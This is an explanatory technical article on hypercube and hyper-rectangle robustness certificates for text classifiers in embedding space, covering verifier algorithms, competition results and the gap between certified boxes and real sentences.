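# Hypercube robustness checks around training points in text embedding space: what they guarantee and where they fall short

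## What does a hypercube check claim?

In a hypercube robustness check of a neural network that classifies text, software turns a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a researcher draws a small box around that vector. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every vector in the box the same label. The technique belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof rather than testing on examples. Most research on verifying neural networks concerns images; work on text began to appear around 2019.

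The standard example is a chatbot that must recognise when someone asks whether it is a bot. In 2018 California legislators banned bots from passing as human to make a sale or sway an election (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021). A bot that has to admit what it is must recognise the question in the many ways people ask it. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, which recounts this law, reports a classifier built on the language model BERT that labelled about 95% of the test sentences correctly but gave confident wrong answers to "r u an machine" and "please tell me you are a person". A proof that covers infinitely many vectors at once is attractive because no list of test sentences can include all such variants.

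Most of the evidence on how well such proofs work for text comes from two studies by a group centred on Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) came first, and *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) is the larger study.

### From a sentence to a label

The encoder, E, is a model that takes a sentence s and returns a vector E(s) of m numbers, called the sentence's embedding. Developers train encoders so that sentences with similar meanings have nearby embeddings, but this works only approximately. The 2022 study used Sentence-BERT, an off-the-shelf encoder whose embeddings have 384 numbers.

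The classifier, N, is a much smaller network. It takes the embedding and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. For example, the encoder might turn "are you a robot?" into a vector that the classifier scores 2.1 for "positive" and −0.7 for "negative". The label N(E(s)) is then positive, so the chatbot replies that it is a machine.

Both studies verify only the classifier, N, because it is far smaller than the encoder. The basic classifier in the 2025 study has 30 inputs, a layer of 128 units and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues estimated that encoders of the relevant kind have hundreds of millions of parameters and judged them too big to verify.

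### The box and the certificate

Let v = E(s) be the embedding of a sentence, and choose a half-width ε greater than zero. The ε-cube around v is the set

B(v, ε) = { x ∈ ℝᵐ : |xⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ ε for every j from 1 to m }.

Every coordinate may move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. Many papers call this set an ε-ball, because it is a ball if one measures distance by the largest change in any single coordinate. A hyper-rectangle is a box whose sides may differ in length, with a lower bound aⱼ and an upper bound bⱼ in each dimension:

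H = { x ∈ ℝᵐ : aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j from 1 to m }.

Setting aⱼ = vⱼ − ε and bⱼ = vⱼ + ε gives back the cube.

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates and the embedding of "are you a robot?" was (0.30, −0.20). With ε = 0.05, the cube is a square that runs from 0.25 to 0.35 horizontally and from −0.25 to −0.15 vertically. Its corner (0.35, −0.15) is about 0.07 from the centre in a straight line. The point (0.36, −0.20) is only 0.06 from the centre but falls outside the square, because its first coordinate differs from the centre's by more than 0.05. A hyper-rectangle around the same embedding could be wide in one direction and thin in the other, for example running from 0.20 to 0.35 horizontally and from −0.21 to −0.19 vertically.

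The verifier needs three things: the classifier N, a region S and a class c that the researcher has designated for the region. In the formulation of Casadio and colleagues (2025), it outputs 1 if it can prove that N assigns all points of S to c, and 0 otherwise. The certificate is a proof of this statement:

for every x ∈ S, N(x) has label c.

The statement is easy to check by hand for a toy classifier that labels a vector "positive" whenever x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.35. The difference is 0.50 at the centre of the square and smallest at the corner (0.25, −0.15), where it equals 0.40. Every vector in the square therefore gets the positive label, and the certificate holds. With ε = 0.10, that corner moves to (0.20, −0.10), where the difference is only 0.30, and the statement is false. For this classifier, any half-width below 0.075 works. Real classifiers are highly nonlinear, and finding the vector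 closest to changing the label takes dedicated algorithms.

The statement applies only to S. In the example, the classifier could give (0.36, −0.20) either label without affecting the certificate for the smaller square. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a collection of regions gives no formal guarantee about the entire embedding space, but they value the result because it covers a large set of unseen inputs.

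The formula does not include the encoder. Suppose a user types "Are you a robt?", one of the edited sentences listed by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) in *NLP Verification*, the preprint of the 2025 study. The encoder computes a new vector for it, and the certificate does not limit how far that vector lies from the original sentence's vector. The proof applies only if the new vector lies in the box. Anyone can check this by running the encoder, which takes little compute for a single sentence, but this is testing by example again.

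The class c depends on human judgement. Gros and colleagues labelled "are you a nice person?" positive and "are you a mother?" negative, because just confirming that one is non-human would not answer the second question. Their rubric has more than 35 categories of utterance, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about the edge cases. If the embeddings of two sentences with different correct labels fell in the same box, a certificate for that box would guarantee that the classifier gets one of them wrong.

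### Accuracy, stability and general robustness

A certificate supports only the claim that was proved, and it does not measure accuracy. Accuracy is the share of sentences for which N(E(s)) matches the label in the dataset. The 2025 study's basic classifier reached 93.57% on test sentences about robots and 94.49% on medical ones, according to the preprint by Casadio and colleagues. Each figure comes from checking a finite list of vectors, and neither measures how the classifier behaves a short distance away from them.

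Stability means that the label at the centre stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. It does not imply that the label is correct. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified robustness, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a model which is confidently wrong at a point can have a valid certificate of stability there, and will then be wrong throughout the neighbourhood. They therefore recommend measuring robust accuracy, the probability that an input is both correctly classified and stable.

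The certificate defined above is somewhat stricter than stability, because the researcher fixes c in advance. The centre v belongs to the region, so if the classifier mislabels the original sentence, v is itself a counterexample and no proof can exist. When c is the sentence's correct label, a certificate therefore shows that the classifier labels the sentence correctly and that this label is stable throughout the region. In an earlier paper on images, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) argued for keeping accuracy and robustness separate by comparing nearby outputs with the network's current output instead of the true label.

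The same paper shows that an accurate network can be far from provably stable. It used the verifier Marabou to check networks trained in the ordinary way on pictures of clothing and traffic signs. The true label held throughout the ball around 1.5% of the clothing test images and 0.5% of the traffic-sign test images. Random sampling gave little sign of this, because a slightly stricter property held at more than 98% of randomly drawn points. The paper therefore set the sampling results aside as deceptively good.

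A classifier is robust in general if it recognises the question however a person words it. Proving this would require defining which sentences count as wordings of the question and showing that all their embeddings lie in certified regions. Certifying individual boxes does neither, even if there are a thousand of them. Casadio and colleagues (2025) concede that a precise definition of similar meaning may not be tractable.

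### Why the idea suits images better than sentences

Research on these proofs grew out of the discovery that an image classifier's label can flip when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to see. A box describes such changes naturally. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is already a vector of 784 numbers, so no encoder is needed, and ε is the largest permitted change in the brightness of any pixel. Casadio and colleagues (2022) point out that "an arbitrary small change to the pixel values is still an image". If the change is also invisible, the correct label should normally stay the same, although the group had noted in 2021 that some pictures are so ambiguous that a small change ought to alter the label.

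Text has no equivalent of a slight change to a pixel. Randomly changing a sentence's letters may produce something that is not a sentence, and readers can usually see the change. Attackers therefore try to preserve the meaning, which can survive a complete rewording or be lost when a single "not" is added. To give the verifier a continuous space, researchers use embeddings, where ε measures a change in numbers that users never see or type. Nobody can tell from ε = 0.05 which typing errors or paraphrases the box includes. Most vectors in the box correspond to no sentence, a mismatch that the literature calls the embedding gap.

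### The two datasets

Gros and colleagues built R-U-A-Robot, a collection of 6,800 utterances. Of these, 2,720 are positive, meaning it would be clearly appropriate for the system to reply that it is not human. Another 3,400 are negative, and 680 are ambiguous, such as "are you a nice robot?", where the person asking may already know the answer. All the positive examples come from a grammar, a set of rules for combining phrases. A toy version joins "are you a" or "am i talking to a" to one of six nouns, which yields twelve questions. The real grammar has more than 150 rules and was extended with the help of 34 survey participants. Because the positive sentences are generated this way, many are close variants of one another. To make the negatives difficult, Gros and colleagues included sentences that share words with the positives, such as "yes, I am a people person. Do you?".

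Both main studies merge the ambiguous class into the positive one, which leaves 3,400 sentences in each class. The reasoning is that a bot does less harm by identifying itself unasked than by failing to do so when asked. A proof that a region is "positive" therefore shows that the classifier treats everything in it as a case where the bot may need to identify itself, but not that the classifier has recognised an explicit question.

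The medical safety dataset comes from Abercrombie and Rieser (2022), in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*. It contains 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are titles of posts on r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, and 1,500 are from randomly selected parts of the site. They used titles because people tend to address chatbots in short phrases. A nurse practitioner graded the medical queries as non-serious, serious or critical, but the upper grades were so rare that the 2025 study merged all three into a single positive class. A certificate on this dataset therefore concerns whether a query is medical, not how serious it is. Abercrombie and Rieser caution that a system trained on their data may not perform well in the real world. The medical queries also vary far more in meaning than the robot questions, which makes the two datasets useful to compare.

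In both studies, the researchers draw regions only around sentences of the positive class. Positive sentences share an intended meaning, whereas the negative class is everything else, from remarks about robotics to small talk, and Casadio and colleagues (2025) do not see it as a coherent category that a region could enclose. The certificates can therefore rule out that the classifier misses a question whose embedding lies in a box, but they cannot rule out that it labels unrelated sentences as positive.

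The 2025 study uses 3,400 cubes for the robot questions and 989 for the medical ones. The preprint describes the centres as training sentences, but 3,400 is the number of positive and ambiguous sentences in the whole of R-U-A-Robot, and only 2,380 of those are in the training portion. The robot cubes thus seem to include sentences that the original split reserved for validation and testing. This does not affect the validity of any single proof, but it makes "training point" a loose description of some of the cubes' centres.

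## How can a program prove something about infinitely many vectors?

A verifier can prove a certificate for a whole region by bounding one number. For a classifier with two classes, let the margin g(x) be the score of the stated class c minus the score of the other class. The classifier labels x as c whenever g(x) is positive, so the certificate holds for a region if the smallest margin in the region is positive. The verifier can show this without finding the exact minimum, because a positive lower bound (a number the margin cannot fall below) is enough.

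### The linear case

For a linear classifier the minimum has a formula. Suppose the margin is

g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b,

with weights w₁ to wₘ and a constant b. In the ε-cube around v, each coordinate can move by up to ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Moving coordinate j costs at most ε|wⱼ|, and the coordinates move independently, so the costs add up:

smallest margin in B(v, ε) = g(v) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|).

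The minimum lies at a corner of the cube. The same argument works for a hyper-rectangle, with a separate half-width for each dimension instead of the common ε.

For w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and the centre (0.6, 0.2), the margin at the centre is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 3. The smallest margin anywhere in the cube is therefore 0.5 − 3ε. This is positive for every ε below about 0.167, so one calculation proves that every vector in such a cube has the same label as the centre. With ε = 0.1, the worst corner is (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is 0.2. With ε = 0.2, it is (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is −0.1 and the label has changed.

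### Interval bound propagation

The classifiers in the 2025 study are not linear, because they have a hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the inputs, then outputs z if z is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any fixed set of "on" units, the whole network is linear and the formula above applies. But units can switch inside the region, and 128 units have 2¹²⁸ conceivable on–off patterns, although most never occur in a small box.

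A network with two units is enough to compare the methods:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.3, with centre (0.5, 0.5).

The margin depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, which equals 1 at the centre and ranges from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε in the cube. When s is at least 0.5, both units are on and the two occurrences of s cancel, so the margin stays at 0.2. When s is between 0 and 0.5, only the first unit is on and the margin is s − 0.3, which reaches zero at s = 0.3. The label is therefore stable as long as 1 − 2ε exceeds 0.3, which means ε must be below 0.35.

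Interval bound propagation is the least computationally demanding way to look for a proof. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and uses them to compute the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer, through to the output. With ε = 0.1, the first unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. To get a lower bound on the margin, the verifier takes the lowest value of the first unit and the highest value of the second, which gives 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.2. This bound is negative, so the verifier has no proof, although the true margin is 0.2 throughout the cube.

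The error comes from combining 0.8 and 0.7, which no single vector can produce. The first unit equals 0.8 only when s = 0.8, and the second equals 0.7 only when s = 1.2. Giving each unit its own interval discards the fact that both depend on the same s. For small ε the interval bound is 0.2 − 4ε, so the method proves stability only for ε below 0.05, a seventh of the true limit.

In deeper networks, such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Casadio and colleagues note in their review that interval methods are the fastest and scale best, but typically fail to certify anything non-trivial in networks of more than about ten layers. The speed of interval methods also makes them useful during training, when developers need a bound at every step.

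### Linear relaxation

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, preserve the link between units by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z ranges from l to u. If l is at least 0, the unit is on throughout and its output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the output is exactly 0. Only a unit that can switch, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Its output then lies between two lines:

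αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The verifier substitutes these lines into the formula for the margin and works back to the inputs. The result is a linear function of x that never exceeds the true margin. The formula from the linear case gives this function's minimum.

In the example with ε = 0.1, both units are on throughout. The verifier substitutes s for the first and s − 0.5 for the second, the s terms cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.2. With ε = 0.3, s ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, and the second unit can switch because its weighted sum runs from −0.1 to 1.1. The upper line for this unit is 1.1(s − 0.4)/1.2. Subtracting it from s leaves a function that grows with s, so the minimum is at s = 0.4. The line equals 0 there, so the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is also the true minimum. For this network, linear relaxation proves robustness for every half-width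 up to the true limit of 0.35.

Zonotopes preserve the link in another way. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, such as a parallelogram or a hexagon in the plane. The verifier writes the inputs as 0.5 + ελ₁ and 0.5 + ελ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. As long as both units are on, their outputs contain the same term ε(λ₁ + λ₂), which cancels when the verifier subtracts one output from the other.

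Linear relaxation is not always exact. Consider a second network with the same centre and ε = 0.5:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(t) − ReLU(t + 0.5) + 0.6, where t = x₁ − x₂.

Here t ranges from −1 to 1, and both units can switch. The true minimum is 0.1, at t = 0, so the certificate holds. But at t = 0 the upper line for the second unit is at 0.75, while the unit's value is 0.5, and no lower line for the first unit can be above 0. The best bound is therefore 0 − 0.75 + 0.6 = −0.15. Adjusting α, as the refinement α-CROWN does automatically, improves the bound from −0.9 (with α = 0) to −0.15 but no further. A verifier that uses only this method has to return "unknown". In a network with 128 units, many such gaps can add up.

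### SMT solving

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is a family of methods for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. An SMT-based verifier uses them to look for a counterexample, which is a vector in the region with a margin of zero or less. If none exists, the certificate holds.

The verifier Marabou builds on Reluplex, an algorithm that extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex introduces a variable for each input, each weighted sum and each unit's output. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions, ignoring the requirement that each output be the ReLU of its weighted sum. It then repairs outputs that violate this requirement. If repairs to a unit keep failing, it splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off, because the unit is linear in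 each case.

For the first network with ε = 0.3, the solver searches for a vector with a margin of at most 0. It might begin with s = 1, a first output of 1 and a second output of 0.7, which give a margin of 0. But the second output should be ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, and correcting it raises the margin to 0.2. The solver then splits on the second unit. If the unit is on, the margin is always 0.2. If it is off, s is at least 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.1. Neither case has a solution, so the certificate holds. With ε = 0.4, the second case allows s = 0.2, and the solver returns a vector such as (0.1, 0.1), whose margin is −0.1.

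Another approach, mixed-integer programming, gives each unit a variable that is 0 for off or 1 for on and uses a general optimiser to solve the problem. In principle these methods always reach an answer, but the number of cases can double with every unit they have to split. Marabou therefore first computes bounds like those of the previous methods to find the units that cannot switch between off and on.

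### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, which Casadio and colleagues describe as a loop, combines quick bounds with case splitting. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest margin in the region. If the lower bound is positive, it stops with a proof. If the upper bound is zero or less, the property fails; a single vector with a negative margin is enough to show this. Otherwise the verifier chooses a unit, splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases, and repeats the procedure for both.

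The second network needs one split, on whether its second unit is on or off. If the unit is on, t is at least −0.5 and the unit's output is exactly t + 0.5, so the margin is 2·ReLU(t) − t + 0.1. The lower line ReLU(t) ≥ t/2 then gives a lower bound of 0.1. If the unit is off, t is at most −0.5, so the first unit is also off and the margin is 0.6. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof for the region that linear relaxation left undecided.

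The verifier can also split the region. For the first network with ε = 0.1, cutting the square into nine equal squares is enough for plain intervals to work, because the bound for each small square is about 0.07. In 30 dimensions, cutting every side into three would produce about 2 × 10¹⁴ boxes, which is one reason tools often split on units instead.

The best-known tool of this type is αβ-CROWN. The α refers to the adjustable lower lines, and the β refers to a way of including the on–off conditions in the bounds, which lets the tool process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

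### What the answers mean

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it reports "verified". It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Interval propagation and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Reluplex is sound and complete, and so is branch and bound if it can keep splitting and solves the final linear cases exactly. These labels assume exact arithmetic, and an implementation may not be sound or complete.

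A "verified" answer from a sound tool certifies the whole region. A counterexample shows that the region cannot be certified, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on it once. It does not show that the classifier mislabels any sentence, because there may be no sentence with that embedding. A smaller box around the same centre may still pass.

Neither an "unknown" result nor a timeout shows whether the certificate is true. If an incomplete method returns "unknown", running the same calculation for longer will not help, and the user needs tighter bounds or case splitting. If a complete verifier times out, more time would eventually produce an answer, but it might take years. Verifiability is the percentage of tested regions for which the verifier finds a proof. A verifiability of 60% does not mean that the other 40% of regions are unsafe, because they may include undecided regions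 as well as disproved ones.

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest in which a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The true answer is usually not known in advance, so when tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed counterexample if it worked. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false "verified" can go unnoticed. The competition's longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

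One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, addresses this problem with 50 tasks that all have counterexamples. Its designers, the αβ-CROWN team, made these hard for projected gradient descent (PGD) to find. PGD is a search that moves a vector step by step towards higher loss and puts it back in the region whenever it leaves. The team's own tool found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the tasks as verified, and CORA wrongly reported 18. The test favours the team that designed it, but the 30 false claims are still errors, and they show that a "verified" result from a working tool is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof.

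### Rounding errors

Computer arithmetic is another source of error. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound prove properties of the network as an ideal mathematical function, but users run a rounded version whose results depend on the software and hardware.

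Rounding errors of this kind can invalidate certificates. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to an existing trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also misled an incomplete verifier, but had to construct a special network to do so. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, found only three papers that took rounding into account. The problem surfaced again at the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples changed the label on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the entries twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

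The danger is greatest when the smallest margin is close to zero. A user can reduce the danger by requiring proof that the margin exceeds a small positive threshold. If that threshold is larger than any rounding error in the classifier, rounding can't change the label on the actual machine. The verifier must also account for rounding in its own calculations, and PyRAT, another tool in the competition, is designed to do this.

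### Four verifiers on the medical queries

In the 2025 study, Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on regions around the medical queries. Each region is the smallest box, in suitably rotated axes, that contains the embeddings of a query and of several rewrites of it by the program Polyjuice. The classifier had been trained to resist changes within these boxes.

| Verifier | Main method | Shape of the regions | Verifiability |
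|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | Hyper-rectangles | 88.41% |
| Marabou | SMT solving | Hyper-rectangles | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Linear relaxation | Hyper-rectangles | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | Hyper-rectangles | 29.10% |

αβ-CROWN verified 31 percentage points more of the regions than ERAN. If its proofs are correct and both tools checked the same classifier, ERAN failed to prove the certificate for at least 31% of the regions even though it holds there. CORA's two results differ partly because one is for boxes and the other is for zonotopes. A zonotope usually encloses the same sentences more tightly than a box, and a smaller region is easier to verify but covers fewer vectors. Casadio and colleagues caution against comparing the shapes directly because the complete verifiers do not support zonotopes.

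The gap between αβ-CROWN and Marabou is harder to explain. Two complete verifiers that run to the end on the same problems must agree, yet these differ by about six percentage points, or 61 of the 989 regions. Casadio and colleagues write earlier in the study that Marabou proves more than αβ-CROWN, but their table shows the opposite. They do not give time limits or settings for the comparison. Marabou most likely ran out of time on some regions, but the tools may also have checked different classifiers. The Marabou and ERAN figures are the same as in an earlier experiment in the study, and the percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of regions, which suggests that they are averages over several training runs.

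The 2025 competition supports the first explanation. It included safeNLP, a benchmark that Casadio and three colleagues built from the robot questions and the medical queries. The classifiers have the same layout as those in the 2025 study, but the 1,080 boxes come from a different mix of edited sentences. With 20 seconds per box, αβ-CROWN settled every case, proving 433 boxes and finding counterexamples in the other 647. PyRAT, which its developers also describe as complete for ReLU networks, found all 647 counterexamples but proved only 331 of the 433 boxes that hold, leaving 102 undecided, or 9% of the total. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore fall short by more than Marabou did. Marabou is not among the seven tools with results in 2025, so the benchmark does not compare them directly.

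On the same benchmark, a tool's category did not determine how well it performed. CORA's competition version, which adds case splitting, proved 338 boxes safe, slightly more than PyRAT. SobolBox, which samples points instead of computing guaranteed bounds, reported at least 795 boxes as safe, although only 433 are.

The choice of verifier can reverse a conclusion about the classifier. Casadio and colleagues also tested cubes with ε = 0.05 around the medical queries. With ERAN, verifiability was 5.00% for the basic classifier and 2.83% for the one trained on the Polyjuice boxes, so the training appeared to do harm. With Marabou, the figures were 37.96% and 57.45%, an improvement of almost 20 points. Marabou's figures are closer to the true share of stable regions because ERAN leaves so many cases undecided. Verifiability depends on both the classifier and the verifier, so studies that use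 different verifiers are hard to compare.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The safeNLP results show that the best tools now routinely check classifiers with a few thousand parameters. Kaulen and colleagues find that the leading verifiers are converging on a single design, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. αβ-CROWN, which uses this design, came first in the 2025 competition. According to *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026), the next competition's results were due to be presented in Lisbon in July 2026.

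The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. αβ-CROWN settled all 18 tasks in a benchmark on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, proving 17 and finding a counterexample for the other. However, some of these tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. Another set included networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs could vary.

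Transformers, the type of network used as sentence encoders, are harder to verify. Their attention mechanism multiplies computed quantities together, so their behaviour can't be split into a finite number of linear cases, as a ReLU network's can. The competition's transformer benchmark used two small image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, which labelled only about 60% of images correctly. Each colour value could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The αβ-CROWN team had removed the images that were easy to verify and those for which PGD found a counterexample. That left 200 tasks with a limit of 100 seconds each, of which αβ-CROWN proved 125, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. No tool found a counterexample, so at least some of the unproved properties may also hold.

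The smallest encoder in the 2025 study has 22 million parameters, about 290 times as many as the larger of these two transformers. The other two encoders have 1.3 and 2.7 billion. Casadio and colleagues list earlier proofs for text transformers with around a million parameters. Those proofs use incomplete methods and start from regions around word vectors. For transformers with 100 million to a billion parameters, they list only randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly changed copies of the input and takes the most frequent label. Its guarantees apply to this smoothed classifier rather than the original, and have a small probability of being wrong.

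## How large should the regions be, and should they all be the same size?

αβ-CROWN can settle every box in a benchmark built from the robot questions and the medical queries, so the value of a proof depends mainly on which boxes the researcher draws. A small box is easy to verify but may contain no sentence except the one at its centre. A large box may contain many sentences, but the classifier is more likely to change its label somewhere inside.

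### Verifiability and generalisability

Casadio and colleagues (2025) measure both sides of this choice. Suppose a researcher draws regions S₁, …, Sₗ and assigns the class cᵢ to region Sᵢ. Let V(N, Sᵢ, cᵢ) be the verifier's output for the classifier N: 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise. Then

verifiability = [V(N, S₁, c₁) + … + V(N, Sₗ, cₗ)] / l.

Let T be the set of embeddings of newly edited sentences, and let |T| be their number. Then

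generalisability = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |T|.

An edited sentence counts once, even if several regions contain it. Generalisability depends on the encoder, the edits and the regions, but not on the classifier or the verifier.

High verifiability can be worthless, because every region could pass without containing a single new sentence. Generalisability can also mislead if it counts sentences in regions that failed. Suppose three of four regions pass and four of ten edited sentences lie in some region, so verifiability is 75% and generalisability is 40%. If three of those four sentences lie in the region that failed, the proofs cover only one edited sentence in ten. Developers need to know this last share, the certified coverage, which can't be calculated from the other two percentages.

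### The distance between the classes

The training data alone limit how large the cubes can be. Suppose two embeddings u and v have different correct labels, and let d be the largest difference between them in any single coordinate. If d is at most 2ε, the ε-cubes around u and v both contain the midpoint (u + v)/2, which differs from each embedding by at most d/2 ≤ ε in every coordinate. Certifying both cubes would require the classifier to give the midpoint two different labels, so no classifier can pass both checks, however it is trained.

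For example, let u = (0.30, −0.20) and v = (0.42, −0.14). Their largest coordinate difference, d, is 0.12, so the cubes touch at ε = 0.06, and the midpoint (0.36, −0.17) belongs to both. If all cubes in a dataset have the same size, they can all pass only if ε is less than half the smallest d between any two sentences of opposite classes. A single close pair then limits the cubes around every other sentence, even if there are thousands. If the half-widths can differ, a close pair restricts only its own two cubes, and the half-widths of u and v must add up to less than 0.12.

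In the 2025 study, only positive sentences have cubes, so a cube can extend past the midpoint without contradicting another certificate. The limit is now d, because once ε reaches d, the cube contains the negative sentence. A certificate for that cube would prove that the classifier mislabels the negative sentence.

Even below the limit, a proof may fail, because the classifier may place its boundary anywhere between the two sentences, including right next to the positive one. Casadio and colleagues do not report the distances between classes, although these are easy to compute from pairs of embeddings. The distances are probably smaller in the robot data, because its creators deliberately included negatives that share words with the positives.

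### Cubes of one fixed size

When cubes grow around fixed centres, the share of cubes for which the certificate is true cannot rise, and generalisability cannot fall. This trade-off is a mathematical necessity because the cube with ε = 0.005 lies entirely inside the cube with ε = 0.05 around the same centre. Any proof for the large cube therefore also covers the small one, and any sentence in the small cube is also in the large one. Experiments are needed to find out how fast each measure changes as ε grows.

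Casadio and colleagues tested two cube sizes on the baseline classifier, which they had not trained for robustness. Its input is the sentence's embedding, compressed from 384 numbers to 30. They created new sentences by making automatic edits in random places: typing errors such as a missing or doubled letter, and changes to whole words such as a repeated word or a different tense. They also used Polyjuice to rewrite the medical queries. This gave 144,500 edited robot questions and 11,209 edited medical queries. They checked the cubes with ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

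At ε = 0.005, ERAN verified 88.67% of the robot cubes and 97.86% of the medical cubes, but these cubes contained only 1.95% of the edited robot questions and 0.09% of the edited medical queries (10 of 11,209). At ε = 0.05, the cubes contained 38.47% of the edited robot questions and 28.49% of the edited medical queries, but ERAN verified none of the robot cubes and only 5.00% of the medical ones. The study's text gives the share of edits in the larger cubes as "up to 48%", but its counts (55,592 of 144,500) give 38.47%.

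The results for the small cubes support an earlier prediction. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) argued in *ANTONIO*, a paper on their software for building such regions, that cubes small enough to verify were very unlikely to contain unseen sentences. They concluded that a proof for such cubes gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy.

In most of the small robot cubes that failed, the classifier probably mislabelled the sentence at the centre, and a cube around a mislabelled sentence can't be verified at any size. The baseline classifier recognised 91.29% of the positive robot questions in the test set, which is not far above the 88.67% of small cubes that were verified. Shrinking the cubes further would therefore have verified few more.

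Some of the failures at ε = 0.05 were due to the verifier, since Marabou reached 37.96% verifiability on the same medical cubes. On the robot cubes, Marabou raised verifiability only from 0% to 1.79%, which fits the expectation that negatives lie close to positives in that dataset. The remaining failures may be counterexamples or timeouts; the study does not separate the two.

Certified coverage at ε = 0.005 cannot exceed 1.95% for the robot data and 0.09% for the medical data. The study does not report certified coverage at ε = 0.05. It can be estimated by multiplying the share of cubes that pass by the share of edits that fall inside cubes, if passing and failing cubes contain equally many edits and the cubes do not overlap. With Marabou's figures, this gives about 0.7% for the robot data and 11% for the medical data. The robot estimate is especially rough because robot questions are often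 close variants of one another, so their cubes probably do overlap. The larger half-width tested is ten times the smaller, so the best common size may lie between them.

The total volume the study reports for the robot cubes equals that of exactly 2,890 cubes, which casts further doubt on the stated count of 3,400.

### Boxes around many sentences

Cubes don't take into account where other sentences lie. If several positive sentences surround a part of the embedding space, new positive sentences may well fall there too. The tightest way to enclose them is the convex hull, the smallest shape that contains the points and every straight line between any two points in the shape. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. But the computation required grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For seven points in 30 dimensions, this is 7¹⁵, or almost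 five trillion. Casadio and colleagues therefore use boxes, which require only the lowest and highest value in each dimension.

The largest region starts as one box around all positive sentences. This box usually also contains negative sentences, so an algorithm shrinks it to exclude them one at a time. For each negative sentence in the box, the algorithm finds the nearer wall in every dimension and counts how many positive sentences the box would lose if that wall moved inward just past the negative one. It then moves the wall that would lose the fewest.

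Suppose positive sentences lie at (0, 0), (1, 0.2), (0.9, 1) and (0.2, 0.8), and a negative one lies inside the box around them, at (0.15, 0.4). The algorithm excludes the negative sentence by moving the left wall from 0 to just beyond 0.15, which loses one positive sentence, because moving the bottom wall from 0 to just beyond 0.4 would lose two.

Shrinking a box to exclude a negative sentence can leave slightly edited versions of that sentence inside. If the classifier correctly labels one of them negative, the box cannot pass. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that large regions may need a cleverer algorithm. Their method moves the wall past the negative sentence by only e⁻¹⁰⁰, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round away, leaving the sentence exactly on the wall.

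The shrunken box contained 50.91% of the edited robot questions and 37.13% of the edited medical queries, more than any other region tested with these edits, but ERAN could not verify it for either dataset. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues had similar difficulty verifying large regions in 384 dimensions, even though a flat boundary could almost separate the classes.

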